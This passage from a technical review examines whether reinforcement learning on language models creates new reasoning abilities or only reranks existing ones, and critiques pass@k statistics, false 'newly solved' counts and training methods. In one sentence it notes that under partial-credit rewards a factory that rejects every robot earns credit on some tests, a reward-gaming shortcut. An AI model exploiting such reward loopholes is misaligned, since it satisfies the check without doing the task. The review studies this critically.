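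At least some of the untrained models could probably chain steps already. For the Qwen models, success on steps and on chains was strongly correlated before training, as one would expect if they could chain and failed mainly because they got steps wrong. The untrained Llama and Gemma models provide much less evidence, because they often scored close to zero on both, and a model that gets nearly every step wrong will fail a chain whether or not it knows how to chain.

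Two of the conflicting experiments started from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned it on single functions, which may have taught it to stop early, while Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to it directly in one of the algebra experiments.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the data-structure experiments also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without any such fine-tuning, and single-step training still did little for mixed chains. Whether a model can chain seems to depend on the kind of chain as well as the model.

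Practice on chains can help even when a model already chains fairly well. *Composition-RL* (2026) links ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. After reinforcement learning on separate problems, four models with 4 to 30 billion parameters solved 40% to 70% of three-problem chains. After training on two-problem chains, they solved 69% to 80%. The models could therefore chain problems without having practised chains in reinforcement learning, but the scores don't show how much of that ability they had before it.

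Training on short problems may also fail to improve accuracy on longer ones. In *Select and Improve*, extra reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems of two to five steps lowered a forward-only model's accuracy on problems of six to nine steps from 57% to 48%. The model already solved nearly all the short problems that suited its strategy, so it had few errors left to correct on them.

None of these papers settles whether the algebra models could already chain, because the experiments don't measure the base models' chaining separately from their accuracy on single steps. Qu proposes a test that could do this, in which the evaluator gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often it finishes the rest. If a model gets 70% of single steps right, it should complete the last two about 49% of the time. A much lower score would suggest that it has trouble chaining.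 Running this test on the original Llama chat model, with both the algebra puzzles and the string functions (with the functions' definitions in the prompt), would show whether chaining was the difference between the two experiments.

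## Following unsolved mathematics problems through training

String functions and invented algebras let researchers control what a model has to learn, but the claim of reranking came from ordinary mathematics benchmarks. In June 2026, Suqin Yuan, Jinkun Chen, Jiyang Zheng and colleagues looked for hidden gains on such benchmarks in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. (They are a different group from the Yuan and colleagues who ran the string experiment.) They took the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested the model on them at several points during training. The trained model solved some of them even while its overall pass@256 was falling. But the base model would also have solved some of them given another 256 attempts.

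### Problems gained and lost

Suqin Yuan and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through the roughly 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, with eight samples per problem in each pass. At each of six checkpoints, they drew 256 answers to every problem in AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

Before training, the model solved 711 of the 976 problems and failed 265. After two epochs, it solved 70 of those 265. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and had lost 152 of the original 711. The total therefore fell to 711 + 38 − 152 = 597, and pass@256 fell from 72.8% to 61.2%. The two percentages reflect the net loss of 114 problems but don't reveal the 38 newly solved ones.

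The base model scores higher in the same paper's main results, which implies about 211 unsolved problems instead of 265. In those results, a response is correct if any boxed expression in it is right, so the tracking experiment probably used a stricter rule. If so, some of the 70 entries may be problems the base model had already solved but written up in the wrong form.

### Testing a single entry for noise

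One correct answer in 256, after none in the previous 256, is weak evidence that anything changed. To see how weak, suppose that the success probability stayed the same, and put the base model's 256 samples and the trained model's 256 samples together. If c of the 512 are correct, they are equally likely to be any c of the 512. The chance that all of them belong to the trained model is

C(256, c) / C(512, c) = (256/512) × (255/511) × … 

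with one factor for each correct answer. The unknown success probability has dropped out, which is what makes the test convenient. (It is a form of Fisher's exact test.)

| Correct answers after none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if nothing changed | 50% | 25% | 12% | 6.2% | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

An entry needs five correct answers to pass the usual 5% threshold. Only 3 of the 70 early entries have that many, and 43 have only one.

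The other 67 could still be real gains. If training raised a problem's success probability from 0.1% to 1%, the trained model would typically get two or three answers right out of 256, and this tenfold improvement would fail the test. The test can provide good evidence of improvement on a few individual problems, but it doesn't estimate how many of the 70 to expect from chance.

### Why selecting failures produces successes

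Consider a problem that the base model has an even chance of solving within 256 samples. It has a 25% chance of failing the first round and succeeding in the second, in which case it looks like an entry even if nobody trained the model in between. For any problem with success probability p, the chance of such a false entry is

(1 − p)^256 − (1 − p)^512

which is exactly pass@512 minus pass@256. So the expected number of false entries on a benchmark is the number of extra problems the base model would solve if you doubled its samples. As long as its pass@k curve is still rising at 256, picking out the problems with no successes guarantees some false entries. Their counts can't go down, so luck can only push them up.

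In the published scores, going from 128 to 256 samples added about 38 problems to the base model's total across the three benchmarks. If the next doubling added as many, an unchanged model would have roughly 38 entries. The same assumption of a steady gain per doubling can be used to predict how many correct answers those entries would have.

| Correct answers, at least | Unchanged model (estimate) | Entries, epoch 2 | Entries, epoch 20 | Exits, epoch 20 |
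|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 152 |
| 2 | 11 | 27 | 17 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 32 |

(For exits, the correct answers are the base model's.)

Early in training there were clearly more entries than chance would produce, perhaps 30 more. At the end there were no more than an unchanged model might produce, although a few more of them had repeated successes. The estimate could easily be off by ten problems in either direction. The base model's curve may flatten, which would mean fewer false entries, but a stricter scoring rule leaves more problems unsolved and so creates more chances for false entries. The late comparison may also slightly understate the gains from training, since a model that has become worse at many problems should produce fewer lucky successes than an unchanged one.

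The right control is simply to draw 256 fresh samples from the base model on the same 265 problems, count how many it now solves, and compare that with the trained model's count. Two other groups have run similar controls, and the counts they found were not small.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled an untrained Qwen3-8B 128 times on each of 60 AIME problems. It failed every attempt on 25 of them. When they repeated the evaluation, the same model solved 7 of those 25, each with exactly one correct answer. Over 110 such comparisons, the average rate of false entries was 17.6%. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), 128 fresh samples solved about 19.5% of a set of problems chosen because the model's measured success rate on them had been 0%. Similar rates would give about 50 false entries among 265 problems. This is only a rough guide because the models and problems differ,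 but it suggests that many of the 70 that Suqin Yuan and colleagues found could be false entries.

On one AIME problem, Qwen3-8B got none of 128 answers right in its first evaluation and one right in its second. A version trained on a stronger model's solutions got 49 right. The usual rule counts the problem as newly solved in both cases, even though the first model had not changed between evaluations.

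Requiring two correct answers instead of one would have removed all seven false entries in the first comparison, but over the 110 comparisons, 5.8% of the unsolved problems still passed. The rate came close to zero only when Xu and colleagues required five. They recommend pooling many evaluations of the base model instead. Pooling 11 evaluations gave them 1,408 samples per problem, and a test against this larger baseline produced no false detections when they held out one evaluation of the untrained model at a time.

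The same caution applies to two larger numbers that Suqin Yuan and colleagues report. Over the six checkpoints, 134 of the 265 problems became solvable at least once. But the checkpoints added 1,536 samples per problem, and if the base model's curve kept its slope, that many extra samples would have solved about 100 of the problems without any training. They also found that 68 problems were solvable at two or more checkpoints in a row, which they consider hard to attribute to one lucky sample. That is true, but a problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts has a 37% chance of showing no successes at the start, and after that a 40% chance of being solved at both of any two later checkpoints. Repeated successes therefore show that the trained model can sometimes solve a problem, but not that the base model couldn't.

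### The losses hold up better

Exits, like entries, can occur by chance. If the base model solved a problem once in 256 attempts, it may well fail in another 256, and it had solved 61 of the 152 lost problems only once. By symmetry, an unchanged model should show as many false exits as false entries, or about 38 by the estimate above.

The actual number is four times that. The base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times each, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such loss. So most of the losses are real, but a large part of the gains may not be. False entries and false exits cancel on average, so they don't bias the net loss of 114 problems.

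Xu and colleagues found real losses in a different setting, where Qwen3-8B learned from its own answers. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, one version of this training made the model fail 88 problems that it had usually solved before, and another made it fail 106. An untrained model showed about 8 such changes. In the run with 106 losses, average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points.

Entries peaked early, while losses kept accumulating. *RLoop* (2025) describes the same pattern, based on comparisons between checkpoints. The model keeps learning new problems throughout training, but the rate of forgetting catches up with the rate of learning and sometimes passes it. A single evaluation at the end would therefore miss much of what the model learned during training.

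### The overtraining account

Suqin Yuan and colleagues explain the losses by what they call overtraining. Suppose the model gets one of its eight training samples right. Taken at face value, that means p = 1/8, and the chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is

1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1 − 10^−15

Further training cannot push pass@256 on this problem any higher. It may raise pass@1 by taking p from 1/8 to 7/8, but it also concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

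A problem solved once in eight attempts may have a true success probability well below 1/8, but this matters little. Even if hard problems are common, with success probabilities spread evenly over orders of magnitude, such a problem has on average only about a 3% chance of failing all 256 new attempts. So only problems with no success in eight attempts have much room to improve at 256 attempts.

The changes during training are consistent with this. The share of training problems on which the model got seven or eight samples right rose from 16% to 64%, so by the end most of the training effort went into problems the model already solved almost every time. Over the last three quarters of the run, from epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

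However, saturation only explains why an update on a solved problem can't improve that problem's pass@256. It doesn't explain why the update should hurt other problems, and every loss in the count was on a problem that the model never trained on. Saturation also doesn't rule out that updates on solved problems extend what the model can do elsewhere. As Setlur and Kumar suggested, a habit that a model learns on easy problems may help it with hard ones, and the early entries on these benchmarks, to the extent that they are real, must have come from some such transfer.

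### Training only on failures

If updates on solved problems cause the damage, leaving those problems out should prevent it. Suqin Yuan and colleagues trained separate versions of the model, each updated only on problems with none, one, four or all of eight samples correct. The version trained only on problems with no correct samples finished with a higher pass@256 than the base model on the difficult benchmarks. Versions trained on problems with more correct samples tended to fall further below the base model.

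The model could learn from problems without seeing a correct answer because these runs used rewards of +1 and −1 and did not compare each sample only with its own group. Eight failures therefore meant eight penalties, whereas under GRPO a group with no correct answers gives no signal. The penalties only made the model less likely to repeat its wrong answers, which shifted probability to everything else it might write.

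The experiment is hard to interpret because the difficulty of the problems changed together with whether training rewarded or penalised answers. Problems the model fails on every attempt give only penalties, those it solves every time give only rewards, and the rest give a mixture. Training on solved problems may be harmful, as in the overtraining account. Alternatively, rewarding correct answers may narrow a model's output, and penalising wrong ones may keep it broad, regardless of the problems. Separating these explanations would require varying difficulty and reward independently, for instance by giving only penalties on easy problems.

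The group of failures also includes many problems that the model can sometimes solve. A problem with p = 0.05 is almost certain to be solved at least once in 256 attempts, but the model will fail it eight times in a row 66% of the time. Suqin Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and note that more samples per problem would give a cleaner group. With 32 samples, only 19% of such problems would be included.

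### A method built on this idea

Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), the method derived from the analysis, weights problems instead of applying a strict cutoff. It uses the eight samples to estimate how much a small increase in p would improve pass@k, and scales the update accordingly. With k = 16, the weight is 6.0 for a problem with no successes, 2.1 for one success, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. BBG ignores problems with four or more successes. It also cuts the reward for correct answers to 0.3, a technique from earlier work.

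The table gives scores in percent. REINFORCE is a simpler algorithm related to GRPO, and its final scores match those of the run with the 152 losses.

| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | BBG, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | BBG, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
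| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the improvement in pass@1 without lowering pass@256 below the base model's. On OlympiadBench, it solved about 66 more problems than REINFORCE. Part of this gain came from the smaller reward for correct answers, which on its own raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench to 74.6%. Stopping training with that reward after 5 epochs raised it further to 77.4%, with pass@1 only 2.2 points below that of the full run.

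The scores are much weaker evidence of new abilities. BBG gained two problems over the base model on MATH-500, none on OlympiadBench and at most one on Minerva. Its ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is striking, but it amounts to three problems out of 30 (19 solved instead of 16). The base model also gained three AIME problems just by going from 128 to 256 samples. By the same reasoning as before, an unchanged model sampled again would gain about three problems and lose about three, and a difference of two or three between the totals would not be unusual. BBG's lead begins at low sample counts and reaches 13 points at 128, so it probably isn't only luck on the last few samples. However, it comes from one training run, tested on 30 problems.

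What BBG mainly demonstrates is that the losses are avoidable. Its totals alone can't show how many new problems the model learned to solve.

### Interference between problems

The missing step in the overtraining account is how work on one problem damages another. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, had proposed an answer eight months earlier. All problems share the same parameters, so an update for one of them changes the model's answers to the rest. For a small update on a solution y to problem x, the change in the log-probability of another problem's solution y′ is approximately

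η × K × A

Here η is the learning rate and A is the advantage of y, positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. K measures how far the two solutions pull the parameters in the same direction. If K is negative, rewarding a correct answer to one problem makes the correct answer to the other less likely. If K is positive, penalising a wrong answer can do the same. The paper calls this negative interference.

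It combines with the rich-gets-richer effect that Setlur and Kumar described. Say a model has two correct ways to solve a problem and uses one in 30% of its attempts and the other in 3%. Training will reinforce the first way ten times as often, so the gap keeps growing even though both ways are right. Methods that suit the problems with the most successes also spread to problems where they may not work.

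Minerva provides the clearest example. The Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes write Python code as part of their reasoning and sometimes reason in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better at first on the training problems, and the models switched to it almost entirely during training. But code had worked better on Minerva, so a model that stops writing code will fail some Minerva problems it could solve before, however much it learned from the training set.

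The more general evidence is less direct. Nguyen and colleagues saved answers that the base model wrote before training and measured how likely the trained model was to write them. Correct answers became steadily less likely, and larger drops coincided with larger falls in pass@128. But a model can become less likely to write one particular solution and more likely to solve the problem another way. This must have happened quite often here, because average accuracy rose over the same period. Both quantities also drift during training, so we would expect some correlation even if neither causes the other.

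Their remedy resembles BBG. It trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong and adds a penalty for forgetting the base model's answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model solved 182 of the 272 Minerva problems within 256 samples, ordinary GRPO solved 165, and the new method solved 195. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the new method scored above GRPO but slightly below the base model.

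Interference and overtraining are compatible explanations. Further training on solved problems has little left to gain, and it can still do harm through interference. But the two explanations lead to different predictions for a model trained only on hard problems. Such a model should eventually forget the easy problems if interference is the cause, but not if the harm comes only from training on solved problems.

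Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, ran this experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They split the MATH training problems by difficulty, leaving out those the model still couldn't solve after training, and trained separate models on each part for 512 steps. The table gives pass@128 in percent.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
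| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems gave the best result of the three on every benchmark, as both accounts would predict, but the model solved only about seven more problems than the base model on OlympiadBench and one more on MATH-500. When training continued to 2,048 steps, the overall score fell because the model forgot problems it could previously solve. This supports interference as the explanation, since the model had no easy problems to overtrain on.

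Meanwhile, the score kept rising on the problems that the base model had never solved. Selecting problems that the base model had failed can't easily explain this, because lucky successes on them would raise the score at the first checkpoint and then leave it roughly level. The model trained on all problems also did much worse on the same set, so it serves as a rough control. Among the results on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, this is probably the best evidence that an average was hiding a gain.

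### Lost, or no longer attempted

When a problem leaves the solved list, the model may not have forgotten how to solve it. Zhou and Li (2026, *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*) examined this with Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution. They grouped the solutions by their opening (the first number and operation) and asked whether a trained model had stopped choosing certain openings or could no longer finish from them.

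In a 3-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 5% to 29% between steps 50 and 275 of training, while pass@256 fell from 60% to 39%. The final model had mostly stopped using some openings, and without help it completed solutions from them 1.8% of the time. When Zhou and Li supplied the opening, such as "4 ×", the rate was 21.2%. The model from step 50 reached 11.3% with the same help, so the later model was better at finishing solutions that it almost never started.

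They also restored some of the variety without more training. Mixing the final model's upper layers with those from step 50 raised the share of valid solutions the model found by 37%, with no loss in pass@1. On longer mathematics problems they found a similar narrowing at the first calculation, but the later steps became a second bottleneck, so recovery would probably be harder elsewhere than on Countdown.

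If a model can stop solving a problem because it no longer tries the right opening, it can also start solving one because it now tries the right opening, without having learned any step that the base model lacked. To test whether a newly solved problem involved a new skill, someone could adapt Qu's test by giving the base model the opening of the trained model's solution and seeing whether it can finish.

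## Training on problems with no correct base-model sample

Some researchers have trained models on problems where the base model gets nothing right, so that easy problems can't hide a gain. GRPO then has no successes to learn from, so each experiment needs outside help to get started, such as partial credit, easier problems or a stronger model's solutions. This help makes it harder to tell how much of the result is due to reinforcement learning itself.

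### A factory game in an invented language

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a collection of programming problems grouped into families that each need one kind of solution. The main experiment used Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories to sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured squares. A factory can remove the first square and route the robot by that square's colour, or add a square at the end. The researchers invented a text language to describe factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have memorised the programs.

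In the HAS family of problems, a factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as one blue square followed by three red ones (BRRR). Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. After training, it solved nearly all of them.

The change is far too large to be luck. However, the 100 test problems differ mainly in the sequence to look for, so the result shows only that the model learned one skill well. Even if the base model failed 128 times on each of the 100 problems, its average success rate could have been as high as about 1 in 4,300.

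One failed answer gives some idea of what the base model lacked. When asked to detect BRRR, the base model planned a sensible program that tracked how much of the sequence it had matched. But the program rejected the robot at the first square that didn't fit, so it would reject the tape RBRRR, which contains the sequence from the second square onwards. The base model also broke the rules of the language in places. The trained model's program returned to an earlier state after a mismatch and kept looking.

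Sun and colleagues say that the trained model discovered a strategy that the base model could not execute. Judging by this example, the base model could already produce the general idea but could not turn it into a working program.

### Getting the first rewards

The model made no progress when it earned a reward only for passing every test. Sun and colleagues then tried rewarding the share of tests passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Partial credit may have encouraged some approaches that don't lead to a full solution. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct.

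Training worked much better when the researchers used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then rose sharply to almost 100%. The researchers call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period with little visible progress.

The rarity of correct programs helps explain the long wait. The model wrote 768 programs per step, so at a success rate of 1 in 10,000 it would find a correct one only about once every 13 steps. Anyone who stopped the run after 400 steps would have concluded that the method had failed.

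Mixing in other problems could make the wait much longer. With 742 training problems and 48 per step, each problem comes up about every 15 steps, but in a collection of 78,000 it would be about every 1,600 steps. Sun and colleagues therefore warn that large mixed collections can hold back learning on the hardest problems, as well as hide it in the average score. They recommend tracking those problems separately.

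The model could also start learning HAS without partial credit, by first practising simple factory puzzles and then a family called REGEX, which involves matching patterns. Another family of similar difficulty, about comparing binary numbers, didn't help. The practice problems evidently had to be both easier than HAS and related to it.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task. Rewards for partial progress did not get training started, but adding easier problems did, with no change to the learning algorithm.

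Partial credit also failed on a harder Manufactoria family, PREPEND, in which the factory must put colours at the front of the tape. The factory can only add colours at the end, so it has to cycle through the whole tape. The share of tests passed rose a little, but no program passed every test.

More of the improvement in DELTA can be credited to reinforcement learning than in the other experiments here, because the model never saw a correct solution written by anyone else. The failed run with an all-or-nothing reward is a control that shows the warm-up mattered. Another useful control would be to fine-tune a copy of the warmed-up model on its rare correct programs. If the copy did as well as the model trained with reinforcement learning, any method that reuses successes might be enough.

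### How far the skill carried over

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different task, writing programs that predict where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the easiest level of six kinds of problem, including rotating containers, gravity and several balls. The base model could already solve some of these, so the ordinary reward was enough.

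The trained model solved 70–85% of new problems at the level it had practised, 50–75% at the next level, 15–50% at the one after that and under 10% at the hard level. An average of about 45% would hide how quickly accuracy falls as problems get harder. The model also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two kinds it had practised separately, up from nearly zero. It stayed near zero on special cases where the motion repeats perfectly, which called for a different approach.

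These results are averages over four runs, not pass@k curves, so some of the gains may come from reranking. Sampling the base model as heavily here as on HAS would show how much.

### A small amount of teaching

For mathematics, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a stronger model as a teacher. They sampled each model 256 times per training problem to find problems it rarely or never solved. The teacher wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions. They then ran GRPO on a range of problems chosen to suit the model's current ability. They did this three times, so each model saw 60 to 103 teacher solutions in total.

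The table gives average scores over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, in percent. "RL" is reinforcement learning without the teacher or the curriculum.

| Model | Base, pass@1 | RL, pass@1 | Curriculum, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | RL, pass@256 | Curriculum, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.7 | 26.6 | 30.1 | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 8.0 | 26.5 | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
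| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 19.8 | 13.7 | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.1 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

The curriculum raised pass@256 for all five models, by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average by 0.5 points. For Qwen3-8B, though, ordinary reinforcement learning achieved most of the curriculum's gain at 256 samples and did better than the curriculum with one sample.

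Across the five models, the base model failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases. The curriculum models solved 226 of these, which would have left 312 unsolved. The actual total was 350, so the curriculum models must also have failed 38 cases that the base models had solved. That is still a much better balance of gains and losses than Wu and colleagues found for ProRL.

Some of the 226 would have appeared without any training. On MATH-500, the base Llama model rose from 56.8% at 64 samples to 73.6% at 256, or about 42 more problems per doubling. If that continued, another 256 samples from the untrained model would solve roughly 40 of its 170 unsolved problems. The curriculum model solved 90, so training probably helped, but perhaps only about half of those gains came from it.

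The low scores of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B are another reason for caution. The model was built for long mathematical reasoning, but here it scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. Scores that low suggest that something other than mathematical ability was holding it back, such as a limit on answer length or how the program read its answers. If so, the training may have partly fixed that problem.

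Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the summary gives the curriculum model a pass@1 of 63.9%, but the full curve gives 46.1% with one sample and 63.9% with two. The pass@256 scores for the base Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems, but the paper reports 86.

Even if the gains are real, it isn't clear where they came from. Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can raise the whole pass@k curve. About a hundred solutions are too few to teach much mathematics, but they can teach habits such as those Cai and colleagues requested from the teacher, which was asked to check its work halfway through and explore another method. Ordinary reinforcement learning is not a sufficient control, because it lacks both the teacher and the curriculum. Separating their effects would take two more runs, one with the teacher's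 solutions but no reinforcement learning and one with the curriculum but no teacher.

### Practice problems made from failures

In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used stronger models mainly to write problems. They worked mostly with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters.

The researchers began with 98 mathematics problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed on every attempt, even though it had finished its answers within the length limit. For each one, a stronger model wrote an easier problem that used some of the same reasoning, and the researchers added it to the prompt with its solution. Another model checked that the example did not give away the answer. With this help, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0 to 46.9%.

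This experiment involved no training, so reinforcement learning did not cause the result. The result does show that a model can be close to solving a problem it fails every time, since one well-chosen example was enough for many of these problems. A control with an unrelated example would show how much the choice of example mattered.

To create training problems, Lu and colleagues had the stronger models split each hard problem into as many as three easier ones, and split those again, up to three levels deep. The stronger models then wrote harder variants of the smallest pieces and combined them into new problems structured like the original. The researchers kept the new problems that gpt-oss-120b solved between one and seven times in eight attempts, so that each gave a training signal. They trained the model on these problems with ordinary GRPO, without training it on the stronger models'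 solutions.

They then returned to about 1,250 of the original problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed on all eight attempts. They also gave the untrained model a new set of attempts, a control that the curriculum study lacked.

| Model | Problems solved at least once in 8 attempts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampled again | 118 (9.5%) | 164 |
| Trained on simple variations of the hard problems | 288 (23.2%) | 694 |
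| Trained on MagicBeanStalk problems | 310 (25.0%) | 840 |

Without the control, all 310 might have looked like the result of training, but with it the gain is about 190 problems. This is good evidence that practice on the new problems helped with the old ones. But eight failures are too few to establish that the base model can't solve a problem, so the result doesn't show that training made any of these problems solvable for the first time.

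Problems can also appear unsolvable because the limit on answer length is too low. On a set of fairly hard problems, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share that gpt-oss-120b always failed from 33.1% to 10.6%.

The gains from training show the same effect. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, the trained model led by 8.3 points at the 16,000-token limit but by only 1.5 points at 32,000, so it seems to have learned largely to finish sooner. On 47 especially hard competition problems, however, its lead at 32,000 tokens was still 10.9 points (27.1% against 16.2%). The eight-benchmark average hides most of this gain. These are scores for single attempts, though, so they can't rule out reranking.

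MagicBeanStalk raised the average on the eight benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8%. Training on existing problems that the model could solve some of the time raised it to 67.0%, so about two thirds of the gain did not require new problems. The way the stronger models built the problems also mattered. In a separate test on four benchmarks, which started from a fixed set of original problems, MagicBeanStalk scored 69.2%, compared with 65.3% for training on the originals and 63.9% for training on simple variations.

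All these runs used reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether another method would have worked as well. To find out, someone would have to fine-tune a copy of the model on worked solutions to the same new problems. They would also have to sample the original model hundreds of times on each hard problem, with a generous length limit, to test whether the model gained new abilities.

### Do the results hold for larger models?

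Most of the models in these experiments are small. DELTA's main model had 4 billion parameters, although a 14-billion-parameter model showed the same sudden jump on HAS. The curriculum study used models with 7 or 8 billion. Cheng and colleagues, who used no teacher, tested models with 12 and 14 billion. After training, the 12-billion-parameter model, from Google's Gemma family, solved more BoxNet puzzles within 1,024 attempts, but its single-attempt accuracy fell, so that score alone would again have hidden a gain.

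MagicBeanStalk uses models closer to the frontier. Training on its problems also raised the average score of a second large model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, from 72.4% to 77.9%, although with only one attempt per problem. But OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it, so even this experiment measures only what further reinforcement learning adds.

Large developers also combine reinforcement learning with outside help. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), Baidu gave its model hints on problems where every attempt failed, and gradually withdrew them as it improved. *QuestA* reports that putting partial solutions in the prompt during training raised both pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics. If the final model can solve new problems, the hints are partly responsible.

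None of these experiments compares a frontier laboratory's leading model before and after reinforcement learning at each level of difficulty, so it is hard to know whether the results apply to the strongest models. A larger base model might have more hidden abilities for training to bring out, but it would also have more of the occasional successes that help a new skill develop.

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the difficulty of the logic problem 3-SAT, in October 2026. This shows great mathematical ability, but such results can also depend on pretraining, tools and very long searches. For an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic used about 60 Claude subagents and 31 million tokens of output. Nobody can tell how much reinforcement learning added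 without giving the model from before that training the same resources.
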